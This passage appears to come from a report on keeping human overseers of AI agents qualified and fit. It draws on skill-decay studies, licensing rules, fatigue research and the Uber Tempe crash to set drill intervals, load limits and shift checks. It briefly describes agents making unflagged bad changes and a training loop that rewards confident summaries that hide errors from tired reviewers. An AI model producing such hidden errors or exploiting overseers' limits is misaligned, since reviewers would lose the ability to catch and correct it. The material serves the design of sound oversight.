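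*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even where they reported little recent practice. They had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, choosing the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. All 16 had trained thoroughly in navigating by radio beacon, but none still practised it.

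The researchers secretly disabled the warning system and introduced false instrument readings to test whether pilots would recognise failures. An overseer faces a similar problem when an agent makes a bad change without flagging it. Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This suggests that attentive supervision may preserve some skill, so the number of shifts an overseer has worked is a poor measure of her practice. But the experiment can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because it had no scores from before they came to rely on automation.

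Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared doctors' performance before and after four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics then used the system on some days and not on others, and the researchers counted only examinations without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

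The doctors may have become less attentive without the AI, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it. The clinics also did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, after Poland suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, and those rates might have fallen anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

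*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no such loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI. After they stopped, their detection rate was no higher or lower than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

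The Norwegian study is larger and its comparison was planned in advance, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, its 95% interval includes a fall to about 23%. It also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm. If the Polish doctors mainly began to miss small growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas suggests, the Norwegian measure could have missed the same effect.

| Skill | What happened | Resemblance to catching an agent's errors |
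|---|---|---|
| Mental tasks, mostly in laboratories | Larger losses than on physical tasks | The work is similar, but people had no practice in between |
| Procedures with a physical component | Half the gain in accuracy gone after about 6.5 months | Slight |
| Chest compressions | 58% excellent with monthly practice, 15% with yearly | Slight, except that the emergency is also rare |
| Recognising a failed instrument without a warning | Frequent problems among working pilots | Close |
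| Finding growths without AI | A drop in Poland, no clear change in Norway | Close as a visual search, but the doctors were not checking an AI system's work |

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues more broadly that a better AI system can make oversight weaker, because it does the work that overseers need to practise to stay competent. The evidence for this is thinner than the article suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of such a loss of competence among clinicians. But the article's remedy, regular practice without the system, takes little enough effort to justify adopting it on weak evidence. The engineer could write a few database changes herself each month to stay familiar with what goes into a sound change.

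### What existing rules require

Several safety-critical professions require recent practice as well as an initial qualification.

| Who | Recent practice required | How to return after a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| US pilots carrying passengers | Three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days, in a similar aircraft | Make the missing take-offs and landings without passengers |
| Operators of US power reactors | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter | At least 40 hours of shift work under a qualified operator's direction, in the post they will fill |
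| US doctors who read mammograms | 960 examinations in 24 months | Up to 240 readings under direct supervision |
| UK military instructors in human factors (how people make mistakes) | One teaching session every six months | Pass an assessment by a current supervisor |

Expiry periods depend on the kind of work. US pilots who fly by sight, with no passengers, can go almost two years without flying, while those who fly on instruments must practise within six months. Casner and colleagues think these limits were influenced by an older experiment, in which pilots kept their handling skills after four months without flying but lost much of the mental skill that instrument flying needs.

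Activity alone is a weak measure for overseers. The 90-day rule works because every flight includes a landing, the manoeuvre it covers. The mammography rule works less directly, but at 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, a doctor who reads 960 examinations will still see roughly 8 to 14. But if the engineer worked only seven days a quarter, she would review about 350 changes, of which about one would be faulty at the rate found in her supervised work. Her company should therefore count the faults of each type she has recently faced, including seeded ones, as well as her shifts.

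The nuclear rules also require tests as well as regular work. Under section 55.59 of the US regulations, reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification programme, which may last no more than two years. If an operator has let the shifts lapse, they must complete the 40 hours under direction and an authorised representative of the plant must certify that their qualifications are still valid, according to the rule on eCFR. This combination of regular work, regular tests and a supervised return is the best of these models for AI overseers.

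### How to set an interval

To calculate how long a qualification should last, a company needs the overseer's hit rate just after qualifying, her hit rate at some later date, and the lowest hit rate it will accept. The company can find that lowest rate by testing the overseer and the agent together to see how far her hit rate can fall before the two are no longer reliable enough.

Suppose drills show that detection falls from 90% to 80% in six months, and the floor is 85%. Under exponential decay, the hit rate after t months is

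h(t) = h₀ × e^(−kt)

where h₀ is the starting rate and k is the speed of forgetting. The two drill results give k:

k = ln(0.90/0.80) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.0196 per month

The time until the rate reaches 85% is then

t = ln(0.90/0.85) ÷ k ≈ 2.9 months

If these figures applied to the engineer, who finished her drills on 18 March, she would need a retest by mid-June. By 30 September her hit rate would be down to about 79%.

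The shape of the curve matters little here, since a straight line between the two results gives 3.0 months and a curve that levels off at 60% gives 2.7. It matters more when a company extrapolates beyond its last measurement. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students trained in resuscitation. Their average retention was 90% after one month, 74% after 18, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42, so the loss had almost stopped by the end. Some researchers have used that curve to recommend retraining after 18 to 24 months, based on a floor of 70%. That interval is much longer than the randomised trial's results would suggest, partly because keeping 70% of a skill is a much easier standard than performing it excellently.

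How long a qualification should last depends heavily on the starting score. With the same k, an overseer who starts at 95% reaches the floor after 5.7 months, but one who starts at 86% reaches it in under three weeks. It would be sensible to give an earlier expiry date to people who score just above the floor. The engineer's rate for silent corruption was 70%, already below the floor, so no expiry date would make it safe to remove her second reviewer.

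The calculation also treats both hit rates as exact, but one person's scores give only rough estimates. If the engineer scored 24 of 30 in September, the 95% confidence interval would run from 63% to 91%. That overlaps so much with her March interval of 74% to 97% that she might not have declined at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 80%, a company needs about 200 faults on each occasion. It could reach that number by pooling the results of seven overseers who each face 30. The expiry period calculated from those results would be an average, so some of the seven would fall below the floor before it ended.

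Finally, the formula assumes nothing refreshes the skill in the meantime. Seeding faults in live work would refresh it and also show the company whether the skill had really declined.

The Predictive Performance Equation, from researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, replaces the average curve with one for each person. Its core is

M = Nᶜ × T⁻ᵈ

M is the strength of the memory, N the amount of practice so far, and T the time since that practice, with recent sessions weighted more heavily. The exponent c sets how much each further session adds. The exponent d sets how fast the person forgets, and is lower for someone who spread their sessions out than for someone who crammed them. A second formula converts M into a predicted score. The user fits the equation to a person's past results, then finds the date on which the predicted score reaches the floor.

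The equation needs several test results per person, which are easier to collect for resuscitation than for oversight. *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020) reports on 475 nursing students who each had four sessions, spaced a day, a week, a month or a quarter apart. The engineer has taken only one set of drills. Until she has taken several, her company would do better to give everyone the same cautious interval, perhaps three months, and lengthen it if pooled scores don't fall.

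### Events that end a qualification early

A drill schedule can't protect the company against a change made the day after a drill. There is no established list of events that should cause an AI overseer's qualification to expire, so the list below is based on what a drill result depends on.

| Event | What may no longer hold | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the model or to its prompt (the standing instructions it works under) | The agent makes the mistakes she practised on | Compare the mistakes of the old and new versions. Suspend if they differ |
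| New tools or permissions | She knows what harm a mistake can do and how to stop it | Suspend for work that uses them until she passes a drill |
| Changed interface | She knows where the signs of a fault appear | Short drill on the new screen before she works alone |
| New type of failure, found here or at another company | Her drills cover the known dangers | Second reviewer for that type until she has practised and passed |
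| Long absence | She is in practice and knows about recent changes | Supervised return, then a short drill |
| Missed seeded fault | Her hit rate is still above the floor | Debrief the same day. Suspend after a serious miss or a run of misses |

A company may not notice the first of these events if the agent runs on a supplier's servers, so it should ask for a fixed version and advance notice in its contract. It can also keep a few hundred old requests, run them through the agent every week on a copy of the databases, and look for new kinds of error.

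Ten releases in a row may each differ too little from the last to affect the engineer's qualification, yet the tenth may behave quite unlike the agent she trained on. Each release should therefore be compared with the version named in her record.

One missed fault is weak evidence that an overseer has become worse. Someone who catches 90% of faults and meets ten seeded ones in a month has a 65% chance of missing at least one, so suspending her for any miss would often remove a good overseer. If the company suspended her only after three misses in ten, she would have a 7% chance of suspension that month, while an overseer who catches only 70% would have a 62% chance. For a fault that could destroy a customer's data, the company may decide to suspend her after one miss, but the suspension should cover only that type of change.

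### If the agent changes every fortnight

A manager could fairly object that these rules would leave nobody qualified. The engineer's drills in March took three days. If the supplier updated the agent every two weeks and she had to repeat the drills each time, she would spend 78 days a year on them, about a third of her working time.

Most updates shouldn't require overseers to requalify. If the old and new versions make the same types of mistake about as often on the same requests, the qualification can continue. If they differ in one respect, a difference drill can cover only that difference. Given what happened with the 737 MAX, the requests used to compare the versions should include some the supplier has never seen.

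The company can also decide when updates take effect. It might install urgent security fixes at once and hold everything else for a quarterly release that coincides with the drills. Two or three overseers could try the new version first, and the rest would need a full drill only if those few missed more problems than they did with the old version.

Short practice sessions can cover part of what remains. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in children's resuscitation, reports that as little as two minutes a month could improve performance. It adds that frequent sessions can raise dropout rates and costs, so a company should schedule practice during paid shifts. Before opening the live queue, the engineer could work through five changes on the new release, two of them faulty.

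These measures won't help if the agent really makes new kinds of mistakes every fortnight. Her old results would then be weak evidence of how well she can supervise the current agent, and dropping the expiry rule wouldn't make her better at catching its errors. The company would have to update the agent less often or give it less power.

### What a lapsed overseer may do

When a qualification lapses, the overseer should lose the power to approve changes alone but keep the power to refuse them and to pause the agent. A mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken approval, and an overseer who spots a mass deletion should be able to stop it even if her qualification has lapsed. She can also review changes and recommend a decision to a qualified colleague, who makes it. This gives her practice while she waits for a drill. If no qualified colleague is available, the agent can keep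 preparing proposals, but none should take effect.

Sometimes a qualification expires a week before the next available drill. *RA 1440*, the UK Military Aviation Authority's rule on air safety training, allows for this. The responsible senior officer or manager may personally extend expired training by up to six months in total, but must first judge that the risk remains tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The request must include evidence that the person has already booked the training.

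The conditions are worth copying, but a six-month extension is far too long for the engineer, whose whole interval might be three months. Two weeks would be enough to arrange a drill. The company should extend a qualification only if it expired because a date passed, and never after a failed drill or a change to the agent, since either gives the company a specific reason to doubt that she can do the work.

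Renewal should require a drill with new faults, and the examiner should score the first attempt before giving any feedback. *Procedural skill retention and decay* stresses separating what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. If the engineer misses the first two corruptions, hears why and catches the next eight, her 8 out of 10 overstates how well she would have done at work the day before. The first few answers are the best evidence of whether the interval was too long.

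Occasional full requalification is also sensible, even for someone whose qualification has never lapsed. The MAA requires the supervisors who assess its human-factors instructors to repeat their whole course after five years, even if they have stayed current. If the engineer only did short drills on the latest changes, she could be well practised on new faults but not have been tested on an ordinary deletion for years. An AI agent may be very different after five years, so her company might schedule the full set of drills annually.

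## Why does a valid record not replace a check of live capacity?

Suppose the engineer had passed a full set of drills on the payments agent in May, at night and with three queues open. Her record would then cover the June shift and still be current. Her manager still couldn't tell from it whether she was able to supervise the agent that night, because by two in the morning she might have been awake for 19 hours.

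An overseer's record from May would describe how she performed then. Her rest, workload, information, tools and authority can all change within an hour while every entry in the record stays true. She can therefore hold a valid record but have no capacity to supervise.

Capacity can't replace competence either. Extra time only lets an untrained person look for longer at evidence she cannot read.

*Competence* here means what an overseer has shown she can do, and *capacity* means what she is able to do at the moment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* summarises a theory by Sterz and colleagues in which an overseer needs both to be effective. She must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise and reduce the risks, be in control of herself (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and intend to do the job properly. A drill mainly tests her knowledge, and because all four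 conditions are necessary, extra knowledge does not make up for exhaustion.

A company could drill its overseers at night, when they are tired and under a heavy load, to see how far their hit rate falls. Someone would still have to check whether a given shift resembles the drill. This check is easier if the record describes the drill conditions in detail, because the manager can then compare the shift with them.

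### Air traffic controllers and airline crews

European air traffic controllers use the term "provisional inability" for being licensed but temporarily unable to work safely. *Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), the licensing rules published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), requires controllers who doubt that they can work safely to stop using the licence and tell their employer immediately. The employer can also declare a controller provisionally unable.

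The agency's guidance lists fatigue, stress, sickness, injury and the influence of psychoactive substances as examples of grounds for inability. Inability on these grounds should generally end before the next scheduled shift, and should last no more than seven days, so that the controller can consult an aviation doctor. Suspending or revoking the licence is a separate step for the licensing authority.

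The rules don't completely separate competence from capacity, because the guidance also lists failure to meet the workplace's competence requirements as a ground. The seven-day limit sensibly doesn't apply to that ground, since a missing skill, unlike tiredness, can't be fixed by a week off.

The engineer's company could copy two features of these rules. A controller who doubts their own fitness does not have to prove that they are unfit. The employer's procedure must also be objective, transparent and non-discriminatory, which makes it harder for a manager to sideline someone by calling them tired. An older version of the guidance, in force until August 2024, told employers to plan how the service would continue without an unfit controller. The current version omits this, but the company should still make such a plan, because an overseer who knows that nobody can replace her will be slow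 to admit that she is exhausted.

US airline crews must declare that they are fit before each flight, however recently they passed a test. They can do this by signing the document that releases the flight. The FAA's *Fitness for Duty* (2012) defines "fit" as physiologically and mentally prepared to perform one's duties at the highest degree of safety. In a legal interpretation, the FAA (2015) applied the requirement to every segment of a working day, so a pilot who declared fitness before a morning flight must do so again before an afternoon one.

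An airline and its crew share responsibility for the crew's fitness to fly. The airline must provide at least 10 hours of rest, including an opportunity for 8 hours of uninterrupted sleep, and the crew must use it to sleep. Once a pilot reports being too tired, the FAA's *14 CFR 117.5* (2012) forbids the airline to let them start or continue duty, and the airline must find a fit replacement. For long flights with extra pilots, a later FAA letter repeats that rested colleagues should take over a tired pilot's duties if they can.

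An overseer's shift isn't divided into flights, so the company could ask for the declaration at the start of the shift, after each break and whenever it adds a queue.

The FAA's advice on sleep also shows why the June shift was a bad idea. Most adults begin to slow down and lose alertness after about 16 hours awake, and people who sleep at night are least alert between about 2 and 6 a.m. If the engineer woke at 7 a.m. for an ordinary working day and the shift ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., she might feel fine at the start, but she would have been awake for 16 hours by 11 p.m. and 23 by the end. Her manager should therefore ask how long she will have been awake when the shift ends. To stay within 16 hours, she would have to sleep until 2 p.m.

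### The Uber crash in Tempe

A rested overseer may still not be watching. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

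On paper the operator was well prepared. She had completed a three-week training programme and later refresher classes, and had since driven the same route 73 times with the automated system on. Uber's programme used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as the woman did that night. The operator had no reprimands, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

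A television show was streaming on her phone during the trip. She spent nearly a third of the journey looking down towards it and looked up about one second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB found that neither fatigue nor the operator's knowledge of the system was a factor. She had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before and had been driving for about 45 minutes. Checking her training record and asking about rest at the start of her shift would therefore probably have revealed no problem. Only a check during the trip could have shown that she had stopped watching the road.

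Uber had the equipment for such a check. A camera in each car faced the operator, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

Her working conditions had also changed. When she joined in June 2017, test cars carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to take notes. About five months before the crash, Uber introduced a tablet that made note-taking easier and began testing with one operator per car. She now had to do both jobs and sometimes look away from the road to use the tablet, with nobody beside her to notice if her attention wandered. Her training record would have been the same before and after this change.

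The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It also described her long distraction as typical of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that rarely fails, and counted Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Whether the crash is seen as misconduct by an operator who could have supervised but chose not to, or as a result of complacency, Uber could not infer from good training that anyone was watching the road.

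Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and notify a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that these measures began to address the problem.

### How many reviews fit into an hour

Load is easier to measure than attention. If the engineer needs six minutes on average to review a change properly, she can handle 10 an hour. But she can't comfortably keep up with 10 arrivals an hour, because changes come in clusters, some take much longer than six minutes, and she can't use quiet spells to review changes that haven't arrived yet.

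In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from the arrival of a change to her decision, including the review itself, is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes she can review in an hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 70% | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
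| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

If the company wants a decision within 20 minutes on average, she can take seven changes an hour. Her usual load of 50 changes in an eight-hour day is within that limit, at just over six an hour. If three queues each sent her three payments an hour, she would receive nine, and the average payment would wait an hour for a decision. If each queue sent four, she would receive twelve an hour, and the backlog would grow by two every hour.

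Many decisions can be late even when the average time is within the limit. At seven arrivals an hour, about 37% of changes would take longer than 20 minutes. To decide 95% of them within 20 minutes, she could take only about one an hour.

The model assumes that changes arrive at random and that review times vary widely. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average at eight arrivals an hour would be 18 minutes instead of 30. Real reviews probably fall between these cases, so the company should time its own.

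Tiredness and load make each other worse. If eight reviews arrive an hour and a tired engineer takes seven minutes on each instead of six, the average time from arrival to completion rises from 30 minutes to 105.

The formula also assumes that she gives each change the time it needs, but people with a long queue may hurry. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states that the volume of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer's available time. Beyond that limit, some items go unreviewed or each one gets less scrutiny. With 12 payments an hour, the engineer could clear the queue by spending five minutes on each, and the waiting times would look acceptable. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites supporting evidence from patent offices. When promotion left examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents,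 which were less valid on average.

In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 test answers in their own field, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Some AI companies have far more flagged activity than people could read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's voluntary reporting that its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and people review about 50. At six minutes each, reading every flagged transcript would take 10,000 hours a week, or 250 people working full time. The people who review those 50 may have plenty of time for each, so they could pass a check of their capacity even though no person reads 99.95% of the flagged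 transcripts. A company therefore also has to decide how much of the work a person should see.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of machines one person can supervise. *Fan-out: Measuring Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) estimates it by dividing the time a robot stays usefully active by the time a person has to spend on it. Suppose a database agent works alone for 24 minutes and then needs a six-minute review by an engineer. Each cycle lasts 30 minutes, so the engineer could supervise 30 ÷ 6 = 5 agents.

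Five is an upper limit because it assumes that she reviews for every minute of the shift and that each agent finishes exactly when she becomes free. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the time that drones lose while waiting for their operator, who may be busy with another drone, working out what this one was doing, or unaware that it needs help. Including these delays considerably reduced the number of drones that one person could control in their simulations. If the engineer needs another six minutes to recall what each agent was working on, her fan-out falls to (24 + 12) ÷ 12 = 3.

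The effect of exceeding this number depends on her role. At an approval gate, agents that stop to wait for her will sit idle, and somebody will complain. If she has a veto switch instead, the agents carry on, so nobody may notice the overload until something goes wrong. A company should therefore leave a larger margin where agents act without waiting for approval.

Fan-out also assumes that the agents need attention at different times. Agents built on the same model could all start to fail after one bad update. The engineer would then need a single control that pauses all of them, since she wouldn't have time to stop them one by one.

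### Setting a limit for each reviewer

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, set separately for each risk level and time period. The organisation would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers escalate or override a decision, and how many seeded errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

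The proposal sets no numerical limit. A universal one would make little sense, because renaming a column takes less thought than deleting customers' records. But the proposal describes a test that an organisation could use to find a limit. People first judge a set of past cases with ample time to establish the right answers. The organisation then measures how many of the faults overseers catch at their normal workload. The engineer's company could run the test at five, seven and nine changes an hour and set the limit below the rate at which detection starts to fall.

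The choice of items sent to a reviewer matters as much as their number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when people review every action in equal depth, each action gets less scrutiny as the volume grows. Software can apply fixed rules, such as checking whether an agent wrote outside its permitted folder, and leave people the cases that need judgment. It should send the evidence with each case, because a reviewer who receives only a risk score must either search for the evidence again or trust the score. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest that sending too many actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make a system less safe.

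Hiring more reviewers may only delay an overload if the agents' output keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. That analysis concerns fields such as patent applications, where anyone can submit. The engineer's company controls its own agents, so it can also limit their output.

### People misjudge their own fatigue

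A check that relies on asking overseers how they feel can miss impairment from lack of sleep. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks. Those allowed six hours or less did steadily worse on tests of attention and memory, until some of their scores resembled those of people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. Yet after the first few days, they reported only slight further increases in sleepiness. After two weeks of short nights, an overseer could therefore honestly but wrongly report that she is fit to work.

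The FAA recognises that such declarations are subjective but says, in a passage quoted by the law firm Shackelford, that fatigue training will improve crew members' ability to assess themselves. Van Dongen's results give some reason to doubt this, at least if the training teaches people to rely on how tired they feel. Teaching the engineer to count the hours she has slept would be more promising.

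Attention can fade even in people who are fully rested. Norman Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Reviewing changes is more varied than watching a clock, so the engineer may stay alert longer, but she may still be less alert in her fourth hour than in her first.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long or high-stakes work. These measures don't depend on the overseer's judgment, so a break at 11 a.m. helps her even if she hasn't noticed that she is skimming. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test a particular schedule, so a company has to find out for itself how long its overseers can concentrate.

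The paper also suggests watching for signs of fatigue in the work itself. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or the overseer may disagree with the agent less often or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign also has an innocent explanation. For example, reviews get shorter as someone learns the job, and disagreements become rarer as the agent improves.

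A tired overseer's approvals can have lasting effects if a developer uses them to train the agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer accepts confident summaries that are easy to skim, training rewards the agent for producing them, and the next overseer finds mistakes even harder to see.

A company that wants something firmer than the overseer's word has several options, none of them free.

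| Measure | What it can show | Costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Shift times and hours awake | Long days and short gaps between shifts | Cheap, but the company has to trust her account of how much she slept |
| Short reaction-time test | Slow responses and lapses of attention | Takes up paid time, needs her normal score for comparison, and says little about judgment |
| Camera that follows her gaze | Whether she looks away from the screen | Intrusive, and she can look at a row comparison without taking it in |
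| Review times and refusals | Hurried or automatic approvals | Software collects them easily, but she can leave a change open while she does something else |
| Seeded faults | Whether she is catching errors | Too few in one shift to detect anything but a severe decline |

As with drill scores, an employer could misuse these data to judge performance, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Such monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. For example, if a manager rewards six-minute reviews, an overseer will spend six minutes on each case regardless of how long it needs.

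Tests also fail people who are fit to work. Suppose overseers arrive too tired on 5% of shifts, and a reaction-time test flags 90% of them along with 10% of everyone else. In 1,000 shifts, it would flag 45 tired overseers and 95 fit ones. With these invented figures, sending home everyone who failed would be a mistake about two times in three. A better first response would be a break and a second test, or a lighter queue.

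For the database work, fixed breaks and limits on hours awake and load would probably be enough. Cameras are easier to justify where a few seconds of inattention can kill someone, as in Uber's test cars.

### A checklist for the shift

The engineer's company could turn all this into a checklist that takes a few minutes at the start of a shift. Software can check the queue, logs and permissions, leaving only a few questions for her and her manager to answer. The limits below are examples.

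| Check | When | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does her record cover this agent, task and time of day? | Start | Find a qualified overseer or pause the agent |
| Has she slept properly, and will she have been awake for less than 16 hours at the end? | Start | Relief, or a shorter shift |
| Does she say that she is fit, with no doubts from her manager or colleagues? | Start and after each break | Relief, without any penalty |
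| Will at most seven changes an hour arrive? | Start and every hour | Fewer tasks: pause the less important agents or add a reviewer |
| Is the average decision taking less than 20 minutes? | Every hour | Fewer tasks, then pause the agent if the backlog keeps growing |
| Are the logs complete and the row comparisons loading? | Start and continuously | Pause the agent until they are |
| Did a test of the pause button work, according to a separate log? | Start | Stop the agent by another route and repair the button |
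| Are her permissions active, and may she stop the agent without asking? | Start and after any change of access | Pause the agent until somebody corrects this |
| Does the database administrator answer? | Start and halfway through | Find a substitute, or allow only changes that she can reverse herself |
| Are her review times and refusals within their usual range? | Every hour | A break, then relief if the pattern continues |

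In June, the engineer would have failed the first check because her record did not cover payments. If she had qualified in May, she would still have failed on hours awake, and on load if nine payments an hour were due. Closing one of the three queues would have cut the load to six an hour, but she would still have been awake too long. The shift needed someone else who was both rested and qualified on payments. If nobody met both conditions, the agent should have waited until the morning.

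The engineer and her manager should each be able to stop the assignment, and neither should be able to overrule the other's doubt. US airlines work partly this way. If a pilot reports being too tired to fly, the airline may not assign the flight and the pilot may not accept it. A written promise alone is not enough. In February 2018, Uber's self-driving division sent supervisors a memo reminding them that tired operators should go home if necessary, without being disciplined. According to the NTSB, this memo was the division's only communication with its operators about fatigue.

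As with emergency exceptions, the company should count failures on these checks by shift, not by person, to find out where it has too few reviewers. It has no lasting use for one engineer's results, so it should then delete them after a short time. If nobody has reported being too tired in a year of night work, staff are probably afraid to say so.
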